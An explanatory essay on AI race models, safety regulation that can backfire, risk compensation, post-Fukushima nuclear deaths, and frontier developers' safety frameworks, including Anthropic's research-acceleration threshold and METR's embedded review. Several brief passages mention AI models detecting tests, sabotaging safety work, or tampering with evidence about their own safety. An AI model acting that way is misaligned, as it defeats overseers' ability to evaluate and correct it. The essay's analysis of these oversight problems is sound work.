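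In all of these models, over-regulation means lost innovation. In a model of developers and deployers, a rule can make AI itself less safe, which is a separate problem.

### When a catastrophe would hit every developer

Recent models point to several reasons why developers might not be careful enough, even if a disaster would ruin them too.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more on speed and the risk of doom rises. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as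 well take part and hope to win. On this account, AI executives can sincerely warn of disaster while investing billions. They may want a rule that slows everyone, because slowing only their own firms would not protect them.

Economists use *strategic preemption* to mean moving early to stop a rival from getting there first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a catastrophe shared by everyone, however large, does not affect the decision to move early. A company deciding whether to deploy now or let a rival go first compares two futures, and a catastrophe that is equally likely and equally bad in both gives it no reason to prefer either.

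That argument depends heavily on the word "equally". A company's restraint does matter to it if its rival is more careful or slows down in response. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies whether rivals will slow down together, a question that became topical when the heads of several AI companies endorsed slower development in September 2026. In its model, two firms can change their development speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, there is some chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Each firm's profits grow at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at a rate *β* with its rival's.

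The result depends on the hazard, which is roughly the rate at which disasters strike if both firms race:

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. The extra growth from racing is worth more to them than the danger costs.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and keeping a safe pace are both equilibria. The firms prefer the safe pace, but each will race if it expects the other to race regardless.
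- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium, because even a firm whose rival never slows down gains by slowing for a while.

In one example the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. Measured against its initial rate of profit, each firm earns 0.40 if both start level and keep pace with safety, but about 0.345 if both race. A leader that slows down for a while against a rival that never does earns 0.340. So the firms would gain much more from slowing together than they would lose from slowing alone, and an outside body could make a big difference just by convincing each firm that the other will slow down. But firms race when the hazard is low, and they count only their own lost profits, so a hazard low enough for them to race may still be unacceptable to the public.

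Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder. If firms can hide a new model until they deploy it, one that speeds up can build a longer lead before its rival notices. In the middle range, firms may then be able to keep a safe pace only if the delay is short. Armstrong and colleagues' finding seems to be the opposite because teams in their older model choose once, so they can use information only to judge how much safety they need to give up to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep adjusting, so they can use information to catch a rival that speeds up. Publishing capabilities is therefore most likely to help when developers already have some shared understanding about pace, and it could make things worse when they have none.

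Competition may not be the only reason developers move too fast. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the contest for the prize from two other pressures: developers put a low value on the distant future, and each imposes risk on others. Ending the contest would not by itself make developers value the distant future more.

### How people play the race

All these results depend on assumptions about how developers behave. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a version of Han's race on 338 people recruited online. Participants played in pairs, each acting as a company. In every round, a player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds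 and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize, but a winner who had played unsafely might lose everything. For a player who had been unsafe in every round, the chance of losing everything was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The experiment did not confirm the researchers' hypotheses. Players were about as unsafe when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The best predictor was the rival's last move. When the two players were level, a player who had just played safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to unsafe play if their rival had just played unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was weaker and statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis.

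This fits the idea that recklessness spreads from one competitor to another, but it is not strong evidence. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and a player's last move may reflect the whole history of the game. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much risk the same people would have taken without one. The danger fell only on the players, so nobody had to decide whether to endanger the public to win.

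AI systems may be poor substitutes for human players in the game, though they would be cheaper. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested frontier language models in the same race and found that their strategies were more extreme than those of the human players.

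## How can a rule meant to make AI safer make it more dangerous?

A safety rule can slow useful innovation or, worse, backfire and leave AI less safe than it would be without the rule. Rules usually backfire because people respond by changing something the rule does not cover.

### A weak safety floor on deployers

Most AI products involve at least two companies. A developer trains a general-purpose model, and a deployer adapts it to a particular use, such as summarising doctors' notes. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025; published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026) models what happens when a regulator sets a minimum safety level, or floor, for one or both companies.

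The developer moves first and chooses how much safety to build in. The deployer then adds as much as it likes, and the two share the revenue. In the simplest version, customers pay for safety alone, so revenue equals the final product's level of safety. Suppose that the companies split it equally and that each pays a cost equal to the square of what it adds. If the developer adds *d* and the final level is *s*, then

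$$\text{developer's profit} = \frac{s}{2} - d^2 \qquad \text{deployer's profit} = \frac{s}{2} - (s-d)^2$$

Without a rule, each company adds 0.25 of safety, the point at which adding a little more would cost as much as it earns. The product's safety reaches 0.5, and each company makes 0.1875.

Now suppose the law forbids the deployer to sell anything with a safety level below 0.45. The product is already safer than that, but the developer now knows that the deployer must reach 0.45 whatever level it starts from. If the developer adds nothing, its revenue falls slightly and its costs disappear, so its profit rises to 0.225. The deployer has to add all 0.45 itself and makes only 0.0225, but that is still better than leaving the market. The product therefore ends up at 0.45, which is less safe than it was before the rule.

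| Rule | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Product must reach 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.0225 |
| Product must reach 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.0 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer must add 0.5, product must reach 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In this example, a floor below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer would lose more revenue than it saved. A floor just above 0.375 makes the product about a quarter less safe. A floor of 0.5 or higher cannot backfire, because nobody may sell a product less safe than the original. A floor of 1.0 on the deployer alone doubles safety but eliminates the deployer's profit. Adding a floor of 0.5 for the developer gives the same safety and leaves both companies better off than without any rule.

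The companies could not reach that last result through a promise alone. Once the developer had added 0.5, the deployer would earn most by adding only 0.25, and the developer would foresee this. The law makes the deployer's promise credible, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

Safety can still fall if the companies renegotiate the split. With a floor of 0.49 and a split that maximises their combined profit, the developer's share rises from half to about 88%, and safety falls slightly, from 0.5 to 0.49.

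In the fuller version of the model, companies also invest in performance. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor on the deployer backfires whenever both companies would have invested in safety and performance anyway, provided costs follow the same general shape. A floor on the developer alone never backfires in the model.

The proof shows that safety floors can do harm, but not how often regulators choose harmful ones or how much damage they do. It covers one developer and one deployer. Laufer and colleagues leave open how competition would change the result. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares the problem to making restaurants inspect every ingredient while placing no duties on their suppliers, but cautions that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law.

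The result also depends on customers paying for safety. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, recalls the car industry's old belief that "Safety doesn't sell". Ford seemed to confirm it in 1956, when it offered seat belts for an extra $9 and gained no competitive edge. If customers pay only for performance, companies invest nothing in safety unless a rule requires it, so a minimum standard cannot make them invest less. The danger is therefore greatest where customers already pay for some safety, as they probably do in medicine.

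The obvious remedy is to set the minimum standard above current practice and to place duties on developers too. Setting that standard is difficult because the regulator has to know what current practice is. Even a demanding standard can become weak if practice improves and nobody updates the law.

### Spending safety gains on speed

When an activity becomes safer, people may take more risk. Economists call this risk compensation. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) applies the idea to two states racing to deploy a dangerous technology, where a disaster would harm both. Each state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait.

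In one example, one state is ahead and the two are only moderately hostile. The outcome depends on how likely the most powerful version is to cause a disaster each time someone uses it:

- Below about 17%, both states always use the most powerful version available to them.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can afford to hold back, and the two use the most powerful version only if they draw level.
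- Above about 20%, the leader can afford to wait as well. If the other state catches up, both use the weaker version.

These are the safest stable outcomes in each range, so the states may behave less safely than this. If a safety breakthrough cuts the danger of each use from 21% to 16%, both states go from waiting to deploying everything they have, so the chance that the race ends in disaster can rise. If the danger falls far enough, the race becomes safer again, because the states are already taking as much risk as they can.

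Risk compensation doesn't require a rival. The forum post *Notes on risk compensation* models a single developer that chooses how capable an AI system to deploy. Let *C* be the system's capability and *S* the amount of safety work that others have already done. The developer values a catastrophe at 0 and a world without AI at *k*. If the chance of avoiding catastrophe is *e*<sup>−*C*/*S*</sup>, the developer maximises

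$$e^{-C/S}(C+k)$$

The best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*, or no AI if *S* − *k* is negative. The table uses *k* = 1 and compares a developer that can increase capability without limit with one that gains nothing from capability above 3.

| Safety work | Catastrophe risk, no limit on capability | Catastrophe risk, limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 39% | 39% |
| 4 | 53% | 53% |
| 12 | 60% | 22% |
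| 30 | 62% | 10% |

At first, safety work increases the risk by making a technology worth deploying. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Later safety work made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly. Drivers in NASCAR, the American racing series, can by contrast greatly improve their chance of winning by driving slightly faster, and the post reports especially strong evidence that they offset safety improvements by taking more risks.

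Accepting more risk isn't always a mistake. Air travel is worthwhile even though some planes crash, and the developer in the table is better off each time safety work increases. But the developer weighs its own gains, while everyone else bears much of the danger.

Nobody has estimated how strong this effect is in AI. The post suggests that it may already occur with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. The method makes models more reliable, which may encourage companies to release more capable ones. Anthropic's classifiers also made a wider release possible when the company launched Fable 5, but that alone doesn't show that total risk rose.

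Safety measures probably rarely increase overall risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance*, which presents a related model by Trager and others, describes such an increase as highly unlikely in practice because it requires restrictive assumptions. Usually, people lose only part of the safety benefit by taking more risks, as with seat belts and bicycle helmets. Competition makes this loss larger. Safety research helps most when developers are already so reckless that they have no room to speed up.

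A government that only funds safety research, or only makes companies share their safety techniques, may get less safety than it expects, because developers may use the safety gain to build more capable systems. It would do better to also limit the risk a developer may take, so that developers could not use the whole gain this way.

### Moving development to laxer countries

A strict rule may drive AI development to places that are less careful. The 2023 forum post *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* describes how this could happen in one of its four short stories. After a frightening film, the United States shuts down its AI companies and bans all but the smallest clusters of advanced chips. Some researchers leave for India and Australia, while work continues in China and elsewhere. Within four years the world is back where it started, except that more countries are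 building advanced AI and most of them care less about safety. American safety researchers have spent those years studying systems too weak for them to learn much from. According to the post, this exact story is unlikely, but something like it could happen.

The size of the effect depends on how much work moves and how dangerous it becomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI development carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. A rule would cut this to 4% at home, but the same work would carry a 20% risk abroad. If a share *m* of the work moves and each place contributes to the risk in proportion to its share, the total is

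$$4\%\,(1-m) + 20\%\,m$$

This exceeds the original 10% once more than 37.5% of the work has moved. But if the risk abroad is also 10%, the rule still helps unless all of the work leaves. Displacement alone can make a rule backfire only if the new location is more dangerous than the old one was before the rule, so a looser law abroad is not enough. The total risk could also rise if the move creates extra competitors.

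Foreign competition is easy to confuse with displacement, in which a company moves abroad to escape a rule. A few weeks after the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and then published its weights. This gave users abroad an alternative that the US government couldn't withdraw, but Moonshot had always been a Chinese company.

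In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) criticises governments that respond to this fear by giving up safety oversight in the hope that dominating AI will make them secure. Abiri calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". As in the race models, these governments can all end up with fewer safeguards and no lasting lead. Abiri accepts that AI creates real national security problems but thinks they call for stronger regulation.

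Displacement is a good reason to coordinate rules between countries and to check whether companies can easily move, but a weaker reason to have no national rules, especially where most of the pressure to rush comes from domestic rivals. According to another forum post, *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* (MichaelDickens, 2026), American AI companies are in that position. A national law that binds all of them could relieve much of the pressure even if foreign developers carried on as before.

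### Rules aimed at the wrong harm

A rule can also make companies work hard on something that matters little. In another of the four stories from 2023, a safety researcher called Alice worries that her company has not fully explored a new model's dangerous abilities. Everyone involved knows the law is out of date, but the regulator is holding up the launch because the model is slightly worse at recognising people with facial tattoos or partly shaved heads. Alice's manager tells her to work on that and nothing else, or lose her job.

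Required safety work makes a model more dangerous only if it replaces better work. A company that hires extra staff to deal with the regulator may spend more money without becoming less safe. Alice's company, by contrast, has a small safety team, a deadline and a manager who treats legal compliance as all there is to safety. The problem is therefore likely to be worst at companies that are short of safety researchers, and when the law requires specific tests that quickly become obsolete.

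Companies may also change what they build, or what they call it, to avoid a rule. *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* predicts that companies will describe a more capable and dangerous model as a small improvement on an old one to avoid certifying it again. The post compares this with the Boeing 737 MAX 8. If language models turn out to be one of the safer ways to build AI agents, a badly drafted ban on them could leave developers with a more dangerous method.

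These mechanisms are plausible, but there is little evidence for them in AI. The 2023 post contains invented stories and no data. Its author argues that misdirected effort is nearly universal under safety laws and gives the example of institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects. That example shows that safety bureaucracies can waste effort, but not that they usually leave people less safe.

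### Capture by established companies

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. It can happen without corruption. In the third story, a group wants computing power for a harmless experiment in interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. The regulator refuses, but approves huge requests from leading AI companies and defence contractors. Those companies have long relationships with the government, and officials designed the forms for requests like theirs. A rule meant to reduce the danger blocks safety research and barely slows the developers that create most of the risk.

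In the last story, a law forbids anyone to train a model above a certain size without a licence, which ends useful open-source models. Everybody then has to buy AI from a few large companies, whose profits double. The companies spend the money on growing faster and eventually dictate policy to the government.

In the worked example from Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer earns 20% more when a weak minimum safety standard applies only to the deployer, while the deployer loses almost all of its profit. A large developer would therefore have a commercial reason to lobby for rules on "uses of AI" and against rules on AI models, whatever it believes about safety.

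Regulatory capture can harm competition and democracy without raising the risk of an AI accident. In the race models, having fewer developers usually makes the race safer, so a licence that protects a few large companies could lower that risk while causing those other harms. Such a licence makes accidents more likely if the protected companies are less careful than those they replace, if outsiders can no longer test their systems, or if the companies use their influence to block stricter rules later.

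In the comments on *AI regulation is unsafe*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote that advocates of regulation had not thought very much about how regulatory capture could increase the risk of extinction. Another commenter agreed with the post that regulation often misfires but argued that leaving the most advanced AI unregulated would be even worse. Both may be right. The chance of capture is a reason to make a regulator publish its decisions and to give small research groups a simple way to apply, neither of which requires a weaker safety standard.

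### Weak rules and false reassurance

A rule can change what people believe as well as what companies do. If a model passes an official test, customers may stop checking it and politicians may decide they have dealt with the problem. This is harmful when the test misses the danger and people would otherwise have taken more care. For instance, passing a test is poor evidence of safety if the model can detect the test.

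MichaelDickens accepts many of these problems but still thinks weak rules do more good than harm. MichaelDickens wants an international ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe, and doesn't expect weak rules to prevent extinction by themselves. The case for them is mostly indirect. Whistleblower protections and a duty to publish safety tests could reveal frightening behaviour in time for governments to react. Monitoring developers would give governments information they'd need to enforce a ban.

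The same post, *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, also considers whether a weak law makes a strong one more likely. Politicians may get used to regulating AI, or they may feel that they have done enough. Some weak laws have been followed by strong ones and others haven't, and even a clear sequence would not prove that the first law caused the second. The best research MichaelDickens found is a 1983 analysis of the foot-in-the-door effect, the idea that people who agree to a small request become more willing to agree to a large one. Its results were mixed and sometimes showed the opposite effect. It also studied individuals, so it provides little evidence about legislatures.

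Laufer and colleagues use "weak" differently, so this need not contradict them. The rule they find harmful sets a safety floor at or below existing practice and places most of the burden on deployers. MichaelDickens mainly discusses duties to disclose information, limits on chip exports and rules for the developers of the largest models. Few of these measures give a developer a reason to leave safety to somebody else.

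Disclosure rules can still fail. A company that must publish a safety policy and follow it may write one that commits it to nothing, and developers can optimise for published tests. Campaigning for weak laws can also be a poor use of effort, because it takes time that people could spend campaigning for strong ones, but that doesn't mean passing a weak law makes AI more dangerous.

### Does delaying failure make it worse?

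The broadest argument of this kind applies to safety work in general. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, assume that AI systems will eventually fail badly, that more powerful systems will do more harm when they fail, and that safety measures allow systems to become more powerful before they fail. If all three assumptions are true, safety measures make the eventual disaster worse, just as better equipment means that a climber who is certain to fall will fall from higher up.

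The argument that safeguards could make AI more dangerous can hold even if failure isn't inevitable, as long as the harm grows faster than the probability falls. Suppose that an early failure would kill 1,000 people, and that safeguards would prevent it but allow AI to grow until a failure would kill a million. The safeguards reduce expected deaths only if they also bring the chance of the later failure below one in a thousand.

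A stronger objection is that the climber in the story falls only once. After an early AI failure, people would probably fix the fault and continue, as they have after most industrial accidents, and they would still face the larger disaster. The early failure saves lives overall only if people learn from it or stop because of it. With the numbers above, it would have to lower the chance of the later disaster by more than one in a thousand. That might well happen, but an accident could also lead governments to take over AI development in secret or blame the wrong cause. People also can't ensure that the first failure will be small.

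The argument also weakens once an AI system is powerful enough to kill everyone, because extra power can't increase the death toll. Delaying the disaster then gives people more years of life and more time to prevent it.

Finally, the third assumption fits some safety measures much better than others. Making a model more reliable may encourage companies to build a stronger one, as in the models of risk compensation. But a cap on training, or a system that can shut AI down quickly, limits how much harm a failure could do. Cappelen and colleagues give good reason to ask whether a safety measure will lead to more powerful AI, but not to give up on safety measures.

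### Deaths after countries cut back nuclear power

Researchers have measured safety policies backfiring in nuclear power, though not yet in AI. Reactors can cause rare and frightening accidents. But when governments close reactors or stop building them, power companies often burn more coal and gas, which pollutes the air every day, and electricity may become more expensive.

Japan shut down its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and electricity prices rose more in regions that had relied more on nuclear power. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) used this difference to compare electricity prices, electricity use and deaths at different temperatures. Where prices rose, people used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather. The estimate is about 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities, which had 28% of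 the country's population.

Neidell and colleagues conclude that the shutdown killed more people than the accident. They put deaths from the evacuation at about 1,200 and expect radiation to cause perhaps 130 more, so their conclusion depends on the shutdown having also caused deaths in the rest of Japan. If it did so at the same rate, the national total would be around 4,500.

*Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) links deaths after the same shutdown to a different cause, the government's campaign to save electricity, which set different targets in different regions. Deaths rose where the targets were stricter, particularly on very hot days, because people used less air conditioning. Both studies suggest that the response to the accident led to deaths, but they disagree about how much of the harm came from high prices and how much from the campaign. The difference matters because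 Japan could have kept its reactors closed and still subsidised heating or told elderly people to leave their air conditioning on.

Germany closed about half of its nuclear capacity after Fukushima. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha used hourly data from power plants to estimate how the plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output. An earlier version of the study put the cost at $12 billion a year, including the cost of about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The published version puts it at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths. The researchers estimated these deaths by modeling how pollution spreads and affects health, whereas the Japanese studies used death records. Jarvis and colleagues find that only someone who greatly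 overestimated the danger of a nuclear accident would consider the closures worth their cost.

The largest estimate comes from *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024), which compared the growth of nuclear power before and after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. It estimates that the accident led to 389 fewer plants over the following 38 years, almost entirely because democracies built fewer. It also estimates that each plant would have saved a little over 800,000 years of life by reducing air pollution, for a total loss of about 318 million years of life.

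That figure is much less certain than the Japanese ones. It assumes that construction would otherwise have continued fast enough to nearly double the number of reactors in the world, which is about 440 today. But new orders in the United States had already stopped by the end of the 1970s, as building costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected. Chernobyl changed public opinion as well as the law, so regulation was not the only cause of the slowdown. The estimate also depends on what replaced the missing plants, because a country that builds wind farms instead of a reactor loses far fewer lives than one that burns coal.

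## Do companies' voluntary safety commitments lower risk?

A company usually knows more about its AI systems than a regulator does, and it can change a policy in weeks, while changing a law might take years. Voluntary commitments could therefore avoid some of the mistakes that make laws backfire. But a company that writes its own rules can loosen them or interpret them in its own favor, and competition gives it a reason to do so.

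### How a safety framework works

The most detailed commitments are safety frameworks. A framework sets capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model dangerous without extra protection, and lists safeguards for each threshold. The developer tests its models for these abilities, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and adds the corresponding safeguards if it has.

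One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards for these models include classifiers that block dangerous requests, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model's weights. Other thresholds cover weapons that only a few hundred specialists can now design, AI systems with enough access and independence to sabotage a company's safety work, and AI that greatly speeds up research.

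The tests leave a lot to judgement. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it relies on written arguments about risk. In February 2026 it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective assessments than it would like.

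Anthropic makes these decisions itself, with some outside checks. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, has been able to request external reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. But the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's stock-market prospectus.

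### Weaker promises to stop

An earlier, 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required stronger safeguards for models that crossed certain thresholds. Anthropic promised that if it couldn't put those safeguards in place immediately, it would act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. Many people took this as a promise to stop if the safeguards weren't ready. One critic recalls more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees compared the policy to being tied to a mast.

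Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic declines to follow the industry recommendations on its own, and it remains free to pause but does not promise to.

Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. A pause could raise the total risk in this way, but competition alone doesn't mean that it would. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful developer adds 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe and its rivals add 10. If the careful developer pauses, the total falls from 12% to 10%, unless its absence makes the rivals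 more dangerous. The pause increases the total risk only if the rivals' share rises above 12 points. A one-month pause would probably affect the rivals less than a two-year pause.

A better argument for the rewrite is that it makes honest reporting easier. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research organisation that studies AI governance, reports the concern that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could require very costly safeguards or even a pause. Removing those consequences also makes the report less protective, since the company can now announce that a model has met a threshold and carry on.

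Other developers have made their promises conditional too. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's condition is vaguer. Under a 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's adoption of its safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

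Anthropic reverses the condition, promising to follow its industry recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that promises like this work best if developers can observe one another, but much of what matters happens inside the companies before a release. The danger with OpenAI's version is that if every developer promises only to be somewhat safer than its least careful rival, everyone's standard depends on how careful that rival is.

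### What happened when Anthropic met a threshold

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The danger is indirect, because if AI speeds up AI research enough, every other dangerous capability may arrive before anyone has prepared for it.

Anthropic can meet this threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other, which it used in November, is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress:

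- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be double the fastest it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to cause even greater acceleration.

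Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold improvement. At twice the rate, a year would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Making each researcher twice as productive might not achieve this, because twice the work doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

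*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic reached its decision. In its public August risk report, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. In its prospectus of 26 October, it warned investors that it might notice a large acceleration only after the fact. A week later it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. The day before its November declaration, it wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. Anthropic based the declaration on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, but did not say which models it meant or how much acceleration it expected.

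Acting on a forecast is sensible, because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page two days later, so someone who didn't read securities filings could easily have missed it.

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop training or releasing models. Its plan for this situation has several parts:

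- It will complete ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers.
- It will log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems.
- It will examine its models systematically for dangerous tendencies, partly by studying their internal workings.
- Its own testers will become better at finding jailbreaks than everyone in its bounty programmes combined.
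- It will publish its progress on all of this in risk reports, which at least one outside expert will review.

Anthropic had launched the security projects by April. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached its jailbreak-testing goal on 6 October, almost three months early. That goal covered only the classifiers for chemical and biological weapons.

The industry recommendations for the same threshold go much further. Under them, a developer should make a strong argument that neither a top-tier state nor any insider, including the chief executive, could use stolen weights to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also allow for the possibility that its AI systems have tampered with the evidence about their own safety. Anthropic says following these recommendations is what it would take to keep catastrophic risk reliably low, but it has now met the threshold without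 committing to them.

### What an outside evaluator found

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, also assessed how fast Anthropic was improving its models. It sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

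Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimates varied a good deal with the method. The first four rows of this table compare the current rate with the earlier one.

| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
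| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| An analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Employees' informal estimates of their own speed-up | About 12 times |

The last row measures something else. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that an employee may set up an experiment in an afternoon but still have to wait for a training run, or learn nothing useful. METR treated that poll, in which staff voted with emoji, as very loose evidence.

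METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

These figures roughly fit Anthropic's decision to rely on expectation. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, progress without AI would still be 1.2 times as fast. AI is then multiplying the pace by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. That is short of the doubling that the policy requires, but a modest further gain would reach it. The estimates are so uncertain that the true multiple could easily be above or below two.

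METR's evaluators also changed what the public knew about Anthropic's August report. In the private version, Anthropic had written that the acceleration plausibly exceeded a factor of 2. METR calculated that one of the company's own indicators implied 1.97, so describing it as "less than 2" was accurate but unhelpful. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. They thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

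### What embedded evaluators can publish

METR is an embedded evaluator, the industry's term for an outsider that works inside a company with access to non-public information. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic could not veto their reports but could require narrow redactions.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and say whether a finding depended heavily on that material. It could also list the kinds of evidence it had seen, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models, without giving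 the figures.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued, in remarks that Brinsa takes from the Associated Press, that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a convenient excuse, but it is also a real problem, because publishing a research method that speeds up every rival could make the race more dangerous. Even so, Anthropic doesn't have to decide alone what is too dangerous to publish. A second evaluator with no stake in the company could review the redactions in private.

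METR's access also had limits. It neither requested nor received permission to try Anthropic's unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. The check would have been useful because a company can describe its safety work at length while devoting very little computing power to it.

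Embedded evaluators also depend on the company's goodwill. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access, and disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. Even so, METR (2026) judged in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion about AI research, partly because the report drew on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

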